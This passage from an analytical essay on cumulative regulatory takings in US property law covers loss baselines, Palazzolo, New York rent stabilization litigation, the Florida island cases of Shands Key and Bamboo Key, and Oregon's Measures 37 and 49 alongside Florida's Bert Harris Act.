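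The formula never produces a loss of 100 percent, so the rule for total loss applies only if a later restriction forbids the last beneficial use. If the twelfth restriction does that, the owner has a strong claim under *Lucas*. But just compensation is normally the market value immediately before the taking, which is $167,000 after eleven restrictions. The town would have had to pay $1 million if it had imposed the same ban at the outset.

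### Choosing the starting date

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline, the set of permitted uses, at a chosen date, from which a court counts. For an owner who bought the lot after the sixth rule, the possibilities are:

| Baseline | Value then | Value now | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated state | $1,000,000 | $142,000 | 86% |
| Date of purchase | $377,000 | $142,000 | 62% |
| Day before the latest rule | $167,000 | $142,000 | 15% |

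Measuring from a lot's value without any regulation includes every loss, but this owner paid $377,000 and never had the other $623,000 to lose. That unregulated value is also hard to estimate, because the neighbours would be unregulated too.

Measuring loss from the date of purchase reflects what the owner paid, and Oregon once wrote an acquisition-date rule into statute. But every sale restarts the count. If the lot changes hands after every third rule, four successive owners each lose about 39 percent of the lot's value when they bought it, and nobody can claim for the combined loss of 86 percent.

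Freyfogle (2001), in *Regulatory Takings, Methodically*, argues that courts should define the owner's property as of the date of the alleged taking, because the Takings Clause protects property and property is whatever valid laws then recognise. On this view, the first eleven rules have redefined what the owner has, and only the twelfth can take anything. The argument is consistent, but a court that follows it cannot detect a gradual loss.

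American courts mix two of these baselines. Under *Penn Central*, they usually measure economic impact from the day before the challenged rule and judge the owner's expectations from the date of purchase. A court using these baselines would find that the owner in the table lost 15 percent and bought the lot knowing that the town had already restricted it six times.

### Buyers who knew of earlier rules

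In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court considered how much such knowledge matters. Callies and Chipchase, in their paper *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island*, recount that Anthony Palazzolo and associates formed a company in 1959 to buy three undeveloped parcels beside a pond in Westerly, Rhode Island. Palazzolo soon became the only shareholder. Much of the land was salt marsh that needed fill before building, and the state rejected the company's plans in the 1960s.

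In 1971 Rhode Island created a coastal council, which later designated salt marshes as protected wetlands. Nobody could fill them without a special exemption, which required a "compelling public purpose". In 1978 the company lost its charter for failing to pay income taxes, and title to its land passed to Palazzolo personally. He applied in 1983 to fill eighteen acres and in 1985 to fill eleven for a private beach club, and the council refused both times.

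Palazzolo sued for $3,150,000, the estimated value of a 74-lot subdivision. Rhode Island's highest court rejected the claim, partly because the wetland rules took effect before he acquired title. By that reasoning, only the company that held title before him could have challenged them, and it no longer existed.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that an unreasonable restriction does not become reasonable because time passes or land changes hands. Otherwise, he wrote, a state could "put an expiration date on the Takings Clause". The Court also held that a transfer of title does not turn a regulation into a background principle of state law, a status that would defeat a claim of total loss. Before this ruling, several courts had dismissed takings claims by buyers who knew of a restriction, on the ground that compensation would give them a windfall.

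Palazzolo had not suffered a total taking, however, because he could still build a substantial house on the higher ground, which both sides valued at $200,000. The Court sent the case back for Rhode Island's courts to apply the balancing test, and in 2005 a trial judge ruled against him. Quimbee's *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* explains that building in the marsh, which filtered water naturally, meant removing soil and bringing in at least six feet of fill. The judge considered the proposed subdivision a public nuisance.

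In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island*, Justices O'Connor and Scalia joined Kennedy's opinion but disagreed about how earlier rules should count in the balancing test. O'Connor (2001) thought that the rules in force when people acquire land help to show what they can reasonably expect. She reasoned that a state could redefine property whenever title passed if those rules settled every case, but that some buyers would gain windfalls if the rules counted for nothing. She added that heirs do not lose a claim simply because they invested no money of their own.

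Scalia would have given the date no weight. In his view, reasonable expectations do not include the assumption that an unconstitutional restriction is valid. He accepted that a shrewd buyer might profit, but thought it worse for the government to keep the gain. He compared that to requiring someone who unknowingly bought stolen goods at a bargain price to give the profit to the thief.

O'Connor's view has had more influence. In *Murr*, the Court held it against the family that the children became owners after the rules took effect. *Does the Takings Clause Have an Expiration Date?* points to two appeals court rulings that appeared to depart further from *Palazzolo*. One, *Guggenheim v. City of Goleta*, involved owners who bought a mobile home park already under rent control.

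Even Scalia's position would not help the owner of the lot with twelve restrictions. It lets a later buyer challenge an old rule that was a taking from the start, but if each of the first eleven rules removed 15 percent and none was a taking, the earlier owners had no claim to pass on. Under O'Connor's approach, those eleven rules can hurt the owner because they are evidence that a twelfth was foreseeable.

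### Time limits and final decisions

An owner has six years to bring a takings claim against the United States. For federal suits against local governments, the limit is the one the state sets for personal injury claims, which is three years in New York and two in California. When an owner argues that a rule takes property as soon as it is enacted, the period generally begins at enactment. If a town in a state with a three-year limit adopts a rule every four years, the time to challenge each rule as written runs out before the town adopts the next one. In *De Anza Properties v. County of Santa Cruz* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that an amendment starts a new period only if it changes the ordinance's effect on the owner.

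An owner can instead claim that the government took a particular property by applying the rule to it. The time limit for that claim usually runs from a final decision, such as a permit refusal, so an owner can challenge a rule long after it was adopted. Palazzolo could sue over rules from the 1970s because the council refused his applications in the 1980s.

But the owner must obtain that decision first. In *Williamson County v. Hamilton Bank* (1985), the Supreme Court required owners to obtain a final decision on what the rules allowed, and to seek compensation through the state's procedures, before bringing a takings claim in federal court. If an owner lost in state court, a federal court often had to respect the result, so the second requirement could keep owners out of federal court permanently.

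The Court abandoned the second condition in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). A Pennsylvania township had ordered landowners with graves on their property to admit the public during the day. The Court held that an owner has a claim as soon as a government takes property without paying for it, and can go directly to federal court.

*Knick* left the final-decision requirement in place. *Palazzolo* and *Pakdel v. San Francisco* (2021) made it easier to meet, since owners need not keep applying once it is clear what the government will allow. But if they could still get a variance or an exemption, a court may dismiss the case as premature. Each new restriction can bring another exemption procedure, and the deadline for challenging a rule as written may pass before an owner can challenge it as applied.

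### Uses that already exist

Governments often exempt existing uses from a new restriction. Freyfogle's economic reason for this is that shutting them down makes investments in land less secure, which discourages people from improving it. The exemption also gives the owners most likely to win in court less reason to sue, since Krier and Sterk found that owners do best when a rule interferes with what they are already doing.

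Protection for nonconforming uses is often temporary. Zoning codes commonly forbid the owner to enlarge the use, rebuild after serious damage or resume after a long break. Some also set a date by which the use must end, a practice called amortization. In *City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954), a California appeals court upheld an ordinance that gave a plumbing business five years to leave a residential district. Pennsylvania's highest court, however, held in 1991 that forcing a lawful existing use to end in this way is a taking under the state constitution.

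Delaying a ban reduces the owner's loss. If a business earns a steady income and money earns 5 percent a year, a ban that begins in ten years removes 1 ÷ 1.05^10, or about 61 percent, of what the business would be worth if it could operate forever. With twenty years' notice, the ban removes about 38 percent. Earlier restrictions also reduce the loss from a ban, because a shop that cannot expand or rebuild is already worth less when the town orders it to close.

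### Rent regulation in New York

New York City's rent laws are a real sequence of this kind, though they have not always become stricter. The Second Circuit's *Community Housing Improvement Program v. City of New York* (2023), a decision of the federal appeals court for New York, describes most of the main steps:

- 1920: The state capped rent increases and barred evictions without cause. The programme expired after ten years.
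- 1940s: The federal government froze rents at their 1943 levels, then in 1947 exempted new buildings.
- 1950: The state took over, regulating more than 2 million homes in the city.
- 1969: The Rent Stabilization Law created a Rent Guidelines Board to decide how much rents could rise.
- 1974: A further law let the city renew the controls by declaring a housing emergency.
- 1980s: Some relatives who lived with a tenant gained the right to take over the tenancy.
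- 1993: The legislature let some apartments leave the system when they fell vacant or housed tenants with high incomes.
- 2019: The legislature closed those exits, limited rent increases for improvements, and let owners reclaim no more than one apartment per building for their own use.

Before 2019, owners could also raise the rent by 20 percent when an apartment became vacant, according to The Habitat Group's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Consider Challenge to Rent Stabilization Laws* (2023). The 2019 amendments ended most of that right.

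Landlords' associations challenged the amended law as written. They alleged that regulated buildings were worth 25 to 50 percent less than similar buildings at market rents, a comparison that comes close to using an unregulated baseline. The Second Circuit accepted that the law might seriously hurt some owners. But challengers to a law as written must show that it is invalid in every application, and these owners had bought at different times under different versions of it. The judges thought nobody could reasonably expect any particular combination of rules to last.

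In the Second Circuit's *74 Pinehurst LLC v. State of New York* (2023), decided the same day, two owners challenged the law as it applied to their buildings, bought in 2003 and 2008. They alleged that the buildings had lost 20 to 40 percent of their value after the 2019 amendments, measuring the loss from just before the latest change. The court replied that other owners had lost their cases despite reductions of 75 to 90 percent. It judged the owners' expectations as of the purchase dates, and held that a reasonable investor in those years would have known the rules "could change yet again".

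The property-law blog inversecondemnation (2023) objected that, on this reasoning, people with property in New York should have expected new restrictions. The Second Circuit also made a fairer argument, that the legislature had sometimes favoured landlords, so buyers took a risk that could have benefited them. That argument is persuasive if the purchase price reflected the chances of both looser and stricter rules. But the court's main reasoning would also defeat owners' claims under a law that had only become stricter, because those owners would have had even more reason to expect further restrictions.

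The Supreme Court declined to hear the associations' case in October 2023 and rejected *Pinehurst* and a related case in February 2024. The Real Deal's *Supreme Court rejects last two rent law challenges* (2024) reported that the owners in the related case complained of "an accelerating decline in revenues". Justice Thomas wrote that the issue was important but that the owners' allegations were too general. The Court refused two more cases that November, although Justice Neil Gorsuch would have heard them, according to Brachfeld's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenges to NYC Rent Stabilization*.

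A later case shows how inheritance can reset the date from which a court judges an owner's expectations. Lynette Ciner's grandparents bought a Manhattan building in 1940, before the wartime controls and long before rent stabilization. Ciner inherited it in 2006 and later transferred it to a family company. The apartments rent for an average of $850 a month, while rents in neighbouring buildings start at $6,100, according to *Cert petition challenges New York rent control law*, published by Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the family. In *Tedford's Tenancy, LLC v. City of New York* (2025), the New York Appellate Division judged expectations from 2006, not 1940. This is hard to defend as fair, because the family never chose to buy into a regulated market.

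The New York Appellate Division also found the claim premature, because the company had not applied for a hardship exemption. One exemption compares a building's recent net income with its income in 1968–1970, years for which Ciner's company had no records. Another can allow higher rents if, even with the permitted increases, rental income does not exceed operating expenses by at least 5 percent of gross rent. These exemptions depend on a building's finances under all the rules together, so they come closer to measuring accumulated loss than the court's test does. The family says that it is ineligible and that applying would be futile. In mid-2026 it asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the petition was still pending that August.

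Other owners are challenging the law's effect on empty apartments. They say permitted rents are too low to justify putting these apartments on the market, according to an announcement of the suit by their law firm, the Institute for Justice (Suderman 2025). In March 2026 the city and state asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, again arguing that the owners had not sought hardship exemptions (Law360, *Small Property Owners of New York, Inc. v. City of New York*). The rules tightened again in June 2026, when the Rent Guidelines Board voted to freeze stabilized rents. Six landlords asked a state court to annul the freeze, arguing that the board had decided the outcome in advance (Burke 2026, *Landlords sue Rent Guidelines Board over rent freeze decision*).

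### Whether courts have added restrictions together

No United States court appears to have found a taking by openly adding up the losses from separate rules, each valid on its own. The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Tahoe-Sierra*, where it mentioned the theory that a series of "rolling moratoria" might together equal a permanent taking, but did not rule on it.

In *City of Monterey v. Del Monte Dunes* (1999), the Court upheld a verdict for a developer whose plans the city had repeatedly refused. The developer first asked to build 344 homes on a coastal site and reduced the plan in stages to 190, but the city kept making new demands and finally refused. The jury heard about five years of these dealings, but it did not add up losses from successive laws. Its verdict also rested partly on the test about legitimate public interests that the Court later rejected in *Lingle*.

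Courts are more willing to combine steps when the taking is physical. In *United States v. Dickinson* (1947), a federal dam raised a river in stages and flooded private land. The Supreme Court held that the owners did not have to sue at each stage and could wait until the full damage was clear. The same reasoning could apply to an owner who cannot yet tell how far a series of restrictions will go. However, a single project caused each stage of that flood, whereas successive laws may come from different legislatures with different aims.

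The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that restrictions should be judged together when it criticized a Ninth Circuit ruling. It warned that governments could use successive enactments to take property, "accomplishing by degrees what the government could not do outright". Small losses can indeed add up to a large one, although a large total does not show that anyone planned it.

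### Reasons for judging each rule separately

The formula includes only losses, but governments also add value to land. Suppose that after each rule the town builds something, such as a sewer or a park, that raises the lot's value by 10 percent. Each round leaves 0.85 × 1.10, or 93.5 percent, of the previous value. After twelve rounds the lot is worth about 45 percent of its original value instead of 14 percent. If each project adds 18 percent, the owner loses nothing overall. Restrictions on other people's land can also raise the lot's value. Apart from taxes and special charges, owners usually keep these gains, so paying them for every loss would be one-sided.

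The Second Circuit used a version of this argument in the rent cases, accepting the legislature's view that stable neighbourhoods benefit landlords too. It did not ask how much any landlord gained, so the benefit it cited is weak evidence that an owner's gains offset a large loss.

Owners can also adapt. Someone who can no longer build flats might build a larger house, and if house prices rise, the loss will be smaller than an appraiser assumed. Buyers adapt by paying less for restricted land, so an owner who paid $377,000 for the lot can earn a normal return on that amount, even though an earlier owner might have earned far more.

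Freyfogle argues that property law has to change with people's values and circumstances to keep serving the public. Some uses of land are harmless until many people adopt them. One farmer who drains a field may do no damage, but if a hundred do it, the river may flood a town. Regulators who tighten the rules as farmers drain more fields are responding to harm that has also built up gradually. They may also know too little at the start to write every rule at once.

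Freyfogle does not think every such change is legitimate. A new rule should treat owners in similar positions alike. If it forbids the only main use that suits the land, owners should have had notice and a fair chance to act first, or some other reason to expect the change. It would be better still to plan ahead and give every owner a fair share of what the river basin can bear. These conditions protect people from sudden changes and from being singled out. They do less for a group that repeatedly loses in politics, because each rule can treat everyone in the group alike. Owners of older apartment buildings in New York believe they are such a group.

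Adding the restrictions together would make it harder to decide who should pay. Congress, a state and a county might have adopted the first eleven restrictions on a lot, and a town only the twelfth. If the combined loss counted as a taking and the last government to regulate had to pay for all of it, the town would owe far more than the $25,000 its own rule had cost the owner. Governments would also have a reason to regulate early, when another government was still likely to regulate after them and have to pay.

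## Two Florida islands restricted in steps

Shands Key and Bamboo Key are small, uninhabited islands in Marathon, a city in the Florida Keys. Their owners could once have built one house per acre, but three governments removed that right through rules adopted over several decades. Both families sued, and both cases went to Florida's Third District Court of Appeal, where the owners of Bamboo Key lost in 2013 and the owners of Shands Key won in 2025.

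### From one house an acre to none

R.E. Shands, a doctor, bought the 7.9-acre island now named after him at a federal auction in 1956 for $20,500. According to court records that Marathon filed with the U.S. Supreme Court, Shands wanted to build a holiday complex for his family. In 1959 he paid $1,400 for seven acres of the surrounding seabed to connect the island by road to the nearest large one. He died in 1963 before building anything. His widow gave the island to their four children in the mid-1980s.

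The restrictions came in this order:

- 1979: Florida declared the Keys an area of critical state concern, so changes to local land rules there needed a state agency's approval.
- 1986: Monroe County downzoned the offshore islands, requiring ten acres for each house. Shands Key was about two acres too small.
- 1992: The county began rationing building permits, to keep the population small enough to evacuate within 24 hours before a hurricane. Applicants competed for permits on points.
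- 1999: Marathon became a city and adopted the county's rules.
- 2004: The Shands children applied to build a dock. The city refused because the island had high-quality hammock, a type of hardwood forest, where a threatened pigeon could live.

By then the family could use the island only for beekeeping and personal camping. Most of the loss apparently came in one step, the downzoning. The county valued the island for property tax at $24,595 in 1987 and $1,491 in 1988, a drop of 94 percent. The county had held almost a hundred public meetings about the new plan but had not written to individual owners. Rodney Shands, one of the children and a lawyer in Mississippi, had not read the rules before he asked about a dock.

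The family then asked the city for relief. A hearing officer found that they had no reasonable economic use of the island, and recommended that the city either let them build one house or buy the island for its appraised value of $3 million or another agreed price. The city council rejected the recommendation three to two in 2007, and the family sued.

Gordon and Molly Beyer bought Bamboo Key in 1970 for $70,000, according to *Investment Backed Expectation Must Be Clear for Inverse Condemnation Claim*, a note on their case. The 1986 downzoning applied to their island too. Another county plan, adopted in 1996, classed it as a bird rookery, or breeding site. The plan allowed only temporary primitive camping and no land clearing, according to Midpage's *Ganson Jr. v. City of Marathon* (2016). The Beyers applied for relief in 1997 and again in 2002, after the island had become part of Marathon,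 but did not get a hearing until 2005. That hearing officer also found almost no economic use left, but recommended against relief because the city had given the Beyers development points they could sell.

| | Shands Key | Bamboo Key |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7.9 acres | About 9 acres |
| Purchase | 1956, $20,500 | 1970, $70,000 |
| Zoning at purchase | One house per acre | One house per acre |
| Uses left | Beekeeping, personal camping | Temporary camping |
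| Development points | 12, valued at $147,000 | 16, valued at $150,000 |
| Appeal court's decision | Total taking (2025) | No taking (2013) |

### Why the Bamboo Key owners lost

A trial judge first dismissed the Beyers' case in 2008 as too late. If the 1986 rules took their property when the county enacted them, the time limit had run out long before. The appeal court reversed that ruling in *Beyer v. City of Marathon* (Cortiñas, 2010), holding that the Beyers had sued in time because they were challenging how the rules applied to their island.

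This victory weakened their case. The court also wrote that Bamboo Key still had economic value because it came with transferable development rights, and from then on it applied the *Penn Central* balancing test. The judges seem to have assumed that an owner can claim a total taking only by challenging a rule as written. That was a mistake, because David Lucas had also challenged a law as it applied to his own lots, and a panel of the same court recognised the mistake in 2023.

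In 2012 the trial judge ruled for the city again, finding that the Beyers had no reasonable investment-backed expectations and had waited too long under the doctrine of laches. Laches bars a claim when the owner's delay has put the other side at a disadvantage. In *Beyer v. City of Marathon* (Suarez 2013, on FindLaw), the appeal court upheld the decision, but only for the first reason. On laches, the city had argued that nobody could now reconstruct what the island was like in 1996. The judges were not persuaded, because the island had not changed significantly since the Beyers bought it.

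The court still counted the Beyers' delay against them when it considered their expectations. They had shown no plans to develop the island when they bought it or since. The court repeated its earlier view that landowners who had not started building before the rules changed "acted at their own peril". In 2012 it had sided with another owner in the Keys, Galleon Bay, which had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars over many years trying to develop its land.

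Owners who leave land alone therefore have a weaker claim than owners who hurry to build. The Cato Institute (2017) warned in a brief that the Bamboo Key decision might contribute to a "race to develop" and so defeat the purpose of environmental rules. This worry seems reasonable where restrictions arrive in steps, since owners learn from each new rule that another may follow.

The appeal court's last reason for ruling against the Beyers was that their points, combined with the right to camp, reasonably met their economic expectations. The hearing officer had valued the 16 points at $150,000, according to Midpage's *Beyer v. City of Marathon* (2013). The Pacific Legal Foundation replied that the points were useless to the Beyers. The couple could have sold them, but $150,000 was less than half of what they had paid for the property, since their $70,000 in 1970 was equivalent to about $350,000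 in 2005.

The court refused to rehear the case in 2016. Judge Frank Shepherd dissented, arguing that the court should have applied the rule for total loss and that nobody had properly established what the points were worth. Florida's Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined in 2018.

### Why the Shands family won

In 2008 the appeal court let the Shands family's claim proceed but described their expectations as "minimal at best". After a trial in 2021, Judge Mark Jones found the case indistinguishable from the Beyers' and ruled for the city. He noted that both families had failed to pursue development "in the face of ever increasing regulations".

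Jones reasoned that the children had invested nothing because the island was a gift, so any price they got for it would be profit. This is hard to reconcile with O'Connor's view in *Palazzolo* that heirs do not lose a claim just because they put in no money. Jones added that even if he counted their father's investment, the family could sell the island for its points and receive more than six times what he had paid. But Jones did not adjust for inflation. Consumer prices rose more than sevenfold between 1956 and 2007, so in real terms the family would have received slightly less than their father paid.

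A three-judge appeal panel reversed Jones's decision in 2023. The full court reheard the case and reached the same result in February 2025, by nine votes to one. Judge Bronwyn Miller's majority opinion applied the total-loss rule from *Lucas*, which does not require an owner to have strong expectations, so the family's decades of inaction, which had badly hurt its case at trial, no longer mattered.

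Miller first considered the uses still open to the family. Beekeeping and camping were not economically productive, she wrote, even setting aside the difficulty of reaching the island through mangroves without a dock. These uses left the family with only a "token interest", whereas Lucas had at least been allowed a walkway and a small deck.

The city argued that the family could sell the island to someone who wanted to camp there. Following *Lost Tree*, Miller answered that selling land is not an economic use if the land itself has no economic use. The city also had not shown that property or nuisance law already prohibited building there. Its remaining defence was that the family could sell development rights.

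In Miller, the court rejected that too. It abandoned its earlier decisions, including those about Bamboo Key, to the extent that they held that such rights always defeat a claim of total taking. The change came too late for the Beyers. The two families' cases had very similar facts and differed mainly in the test the court applied.

### Payment for a taking or value left in the land

A government can give transferable development rights to an owner whose land is restricted. These rights allow more building on other land, and the owner can sell them. Florida has 31 such programmes in 20 counties, according to *1000 Friends of Florida's Amicus Curiae Brief* (Hawkins, 2024), written for a planning and conservation group that supported the city.

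In Marathon the rights mostly took the form of points. The city allowed only 30 new residential permits a year and ranked applicants by score. A builder with a lot elsewhere could buy Shands Key and give it to the city, using its 12 points to rank higher. Or the builder could buy only the development rights, and the family would keep the island without them.

The city's appraiser used six sales of land that people had bought for points to value Shands Key at $147,000 for that purpose. Six sales of islands for recreation suggested a value of $46,000 to $60,000. If the island would have been worth $3 million with the right to build, counting the points makes the loss about 95 percent. The city could then argue that the loss was only partial and ask for the balancing test, under which it had already won. The decision to count the points could therefore determine whether the city had to pay for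 the island.

Miller took her answer from an opinion by Justice Scalia in *Suitum v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (1997). Bernadine Suitum could not build on her lot near Lake Tahoe, but the agency offered her development rights that she could sell. The Supreme Court decided only that Suitum's case was ready for a court to hear, and expressly left open whether such rights count in deciding if there has been a taking. Scalia, joined by Justices O'Connor and Thomas, thought they do not count.

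Scalia reasoned that these rights let somebody else build more somewhere else and bring the owner money, but have nothing to do with using the restricted land. If a city banned all use of a $3 million island and gave the owner $147,000 in cash, the cash would reduce what the city owed to $2,853,000, but the ban would still be a taking. Scalia thought a saleable right should be treated the same way. Otherwise, a government could avoid paying full compensation by handing out rights worth much less.

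*Penn Central* was an obstacle because Brennan had counted Penn Central's development rights when he assessed the burden on the company. Scalia distinguished the case because the company owned at least eight nearby parcels where it could use the rights. Miller added that Penn Central still had a profitable use of the terminal, so development rights can matter when the loss is partial. Her distinction is more convincing. A right is worth about the same whether its owner uses it on a nearby parcel or sells it to a neighbour, but it cannot give an idle island an economic use.

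Chief Judge Thomas Logue, the only dissenter, argued that the court had no authority to adopt Scalia's view over *Penn Central*, and that every other court to consider the question had counted the rights. But several of the decisions he cited applied the balancing test, and Miller's reasoning does not rule out counting the rights under that test. Logue also pointed out that Florida law treats development rights as an interest in land. A Florida court had held, for example, that moving them to another property could wrongfully reduce the security for a mortgage.

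Logue's broader objection was that the majority had replaced market value, which is objective, with a judge's opinion about whether a use is productive. The judge in *Lucas* had found the lots worthless, but nobody claimed that Shands Key was. In *Lingle*, the Supreme Court had called the complete elimination of value the "determinative factor" in total takings cases. When Florida's Third District Court of Appeal refused in May 2025 to refer the question to the state's highest court as one of great public importance, Logue wrote in *Shands, et al. v. City of Marathon* (2025) that judges at every level could now find total takings more quickly and easily. He feared they would end up deciding how many acres an island needs for a house, in a place where residents have to escape hurricanes along a single road.

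Logue's evidence about recreation was stronger than his argument about points. People who buy a wild island to camp or fish on are paying to use the island itself. In *Lost Tree*, by contrast, the court had no evidence that anyone wanted the stagnant wetland. Miller never fully explained why a use that buyers would pay up to $60,000 for was not economic. But if camping were enough to count as an economic use, governments could avoid the total-loss rule on almost any attractive piece of land. Logue conceded that it was a serious question whether a return of three or six times the purchase price was adequate after so many years.

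Judge Edwin Scales, who voted with the majority, expected the decision to do less damage than Logue feared, because cities could still offer development rights to settle a claim. The rights cost taxpayers nothing directly, and an owner might accept a generous offer, though Scales doubted that a city could force an owner to take rights instead of cash.

### The last government to restrict the land

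In December 2025, Florida's Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court also declined on June 8, 2026 (Bolado, 2026, *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case*), so the Florida ruling stands.

The family still had to establish what the city owed. Marathon's attorney said the next day that negotiations had not started and that a settlement might involve a seven-figure payment or permission to build, according to Keys Weekly's *Supreme Court Says No* (2026). Monroe County has roughly 3,000 other vacant lots where building is possible in principle. A 2025 state law allowed 900 more homes over ten years, which the state made possible by extending the permitted evacuation time by half an hour.

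The appeal court described how the restrictions on Shands Key had built up, but it asked only whether the rules finally in force left any economic use, without adding up the losses along the way. This avoids calculating the loss from each rule, but it helps only owners who have no economic use left. Suppose Shands Key had covered ten acres and the city had allowed one house there. The family would have lost nine of the ten houses they could once have built, but they would have had to rely on the balancing test, with the same weak expectations that defeated the Beyers.

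Marathon could probably have avoided a total taking by allowing a single house, as the hearing officer proposed. Instead it became liable for a loss that began 13 years before the city existed, when the county downzoned the island under a state-supervised planning system. Marathon had adopted those rules as its own and refused to relax them. Here the last government in a sequence had to pay for restrictions that earlier ones introduced.

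How much the city pays may depend on which rules the court assumes when it values Shands Key. If the court values the island just before the city refused the dock, with the 1986 rules in force, the family might receive very little, because nobody could have built a house there. The family can answer that the 1986 downzoning was itself part of the taking, since Miller's opinion identified it as the rule that stopped them from developing the island. If the trial court agrees, it will value the island as though its owners could still build there.

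## Laws that add restrictions together

American courts judge restrictions on property one at a time, but some other laws add them together. In 2004 Oregon's voters passed a measure that let owners claim compensation for every land-use rule adopted since their family acquired the land. Tribunals that hear foreign investors' claims can treat a series of government measures as a single taking. In 2021 a Canadian court held that the combined effect of many separately approved industrial projects breached a treaty with an Indigenous people.

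A law that adds restrictions together needs a baseline from which to measure losses and a threshold of accumulated loss at which an owner has a claim. A Florida statute is a useful comparison because it mostly does not add restrictions together.

| Law | Baseline | Threshold | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's Measure 37 (2004) | When the owner or the owner's family acquired the land | Any fall in value | Exemption from the rules |
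| Florida's Bert Harris Act (1995) | May 11, 1995 | An "inordinate burden" | Payment or a settlement |
| Investment treaties | When the investor acquired the investment | Loss of nearly all its value, use or control | Payment |
| Treaty 8 in Canada | The promises of 1899 and 1900 | A meaningful loss of the right to hunt, fish and trap | Limits on new projects |

### Oregon's Measure 37

Oregon began statewide land-use planning in 1973. It kept most new housing inside boundaries around its cities and reserved much of the remaining land for farming and forestry. Owners who had bought rural land before the rules took effect often could no longer divide it into house lots. One of them, Dorothy English, had bought about 20 acres near Portland in 1953 and became the public face of the campaign for Measure 37.

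Under the measure, a government owed compensation if its land-use rule restricted an owner's use of land and reduced the land's value by any amount. If the government was still applying the rule 180 days after the owner made a written demand, the owner could sue. The main exemptions covered nuisances, health and safety, and federal requirements.

Owners could claim for rules adopted after they or a family member acquired the land. In the earlier example of a lot restricted twelve times, someone who bought it after the sixth rule could have claimed for the last six. Someone who inherited it from parents who bought it before the first rule could have claimed for all twelve. A sale reset the count but an inheritance did not, which is the opposite of what the New York court decided about Lynette Ciner's building.

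Instead of paying compensation, a government could waive its rules for the owner who filed the claim. But a waiver restored only the uses that were lawful when the present owner acquired the land. An heir who took over a farm in 1990 might be able to claim compensation for restrictions imposed since a grandparent bought it in 1950, but a waiver would restore only the uses allowed in 1990.

By 2007 owners had filed about 7,500 claims for nearly $20 billion, more than the state's two-year general fund budget. The measure provided no money to pay claims, so governments almost always granted waivers instead. In English's case, however, a court eventually ordered Multnomah County to pay $1.15 million.

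The $20 billion overstated what the rules had cost. The economist William Jaeger pointed out that owners were comparing their land's value under the rules with its value if it alone were exempt. Suppose a farm is worth $400,000 under the rules and would be worth $1 million if it were the only place nearby where anyone could build. If the rules had never existed, every farm in the district could have become housing, and this one might be worth $600,000. The rules have cost the owner $200,000, but the claim would be for $600,000. Oregon had also taxed farm and forest land lightly in recognition of the uses owners had given up. Those tax reductions came to an estimated $4.9 billion between 1974 and 2004, and Measure 37 did not require owners to subtract them from their claims.

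The waivers also created problems for owners and their neighbours. The state's attorney general concluded that an owner could not transfer a waiver to a buyer, so someone who had won the right to divide a farm into 20 lots could not be sure that buyers would be able to build on them. Neighbours complained that they were bound by the same zoning and now faced a subdivision next door but could not build one themselves. A waiver took away their reciprocity of advantage without compensation.

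### The retreat in Measure 49

In November 2007 voters approved Measure 49, which cancelled the waivers retroactively. For rules older than January 1, 2007, the state instead let successful claimants build a fixed number of homes, according to the Oregon Department of Land Conservation and Development. Most claimants could ask for up to three homes without proving a loss. Those who wanted more had to show how much value they had lost. Under the text published by the City of Eugene, they were allowed the smallest of three numbers: the homes in their waiver or original claim, ten homes including any already on the property, or enough homes to make up for the loss. About 4,600 claimants had asked to continue under the new system by the end of June 2008, the department reported.

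Oregon owners can still claim for newer rules that limit housing, farming or forestry, but they must do so within five years of a rule's adoption. The loss from each rule is the fall in the land's value from one year before the rule's adoption to one year after, plus interest. If several rules qualify, the owner adds the losses together. Losses can therefore accumulate only over a short period, so an owner whose town adopts a damaging rule every six years can never combine two of them.

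Measure 37 failed largely because it let owners claim compensation for more than 30 years of old rules at once, with no minimum loss and no funding to pay the claims. A law that added up only future losses, and paid once they passed a high threshold, would have cost far less. But even with a higher threshold, measuring losses from the date a family acquired its land would give neighbours with identical land different rights. A planner who wants to keep a valley open would then have to work around exemptions that depend on how long each family has owned its land, even though everyone in the valley uses the same river and roads.

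### Florida's separate accounts

Florida had already passed a more cautious law, the Bert J. Harris, Jr., Private Property Rights Protection Act, in 1995. It compensates owners for some burdens too light to be takings. Under the current text in the Florida Senate's *Relief from Burdens on Real Property Rights* (2026), an owner must show an "inordinate burden". The owner can do this by proving that a government has permanently prevented them from achieving a reasonable, investment-backed expectation for the property as a whole, or that they permanently bear a disproportionate share of a burden that the public should carry. The second test is close to the principle in *Armstrong*.

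The expectation must concern an existing use or a use to which the owner has a vested right. Existing uses include reasonably foreseeable ones that suit the land and its surroundings and already make the land worth more. Housing may therefore count as an existing use of an undeveloped field if the field's price reflects its suitability for houses.

The Act excludes rules adopted on or before May 11, 1995. If a government later amends one of them, the owner can claim only for the burden that the amendment adds. Suppose a 1990 county rule cut a lot's value from $1 million to $500,000, and a 2020 amendment cut it to $450,000. The owner has lost $550,000 but can count only the last $50,000, which a court might not consider inordinate. The 1986 downzoning that caused most of the loss at Shands Key is also too old to count. With this cutoff, Florida avoided the many old claims that Oregon faced,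 but it also excluded the owners whose losses had been building up longest.

Owners also generally have only one year to present a claim after a government first applies a rule to their land. The year starts when the government formally refuses permission to build. It can also start when the government adopts a rule, if the rule's effect is clear and the government notifies the owner by mail.

The Act handles a sequence of restrictions better than takings law does in one respect. If several governments are responsible for a burden, the court decides what percentage each must pay. If this rule had governed the Shands case, Marathon could have asked the court to assign part of the bill to the county or the state. Under the Act, a government that pays also receives the rights of use it has paid for, and no government has to pay for the same loss twice. Without such a rule, an owner who had been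 paid for five restrictions might try to count them again when a government imposed a sixth.

The Act still worries local governments. Florida Sea Grant (2022) found that the state requires coastal communities to plan for flooding from rising seas but has not given them extra protection from claims when they do so. A town that tightens its building rules as the water rises may therefore owe money for following state policy. The legislature has dealt with some other difficulties one at a time, for example by exempting counties that adopt federal flood insurance maps.

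### Creeping expropriation

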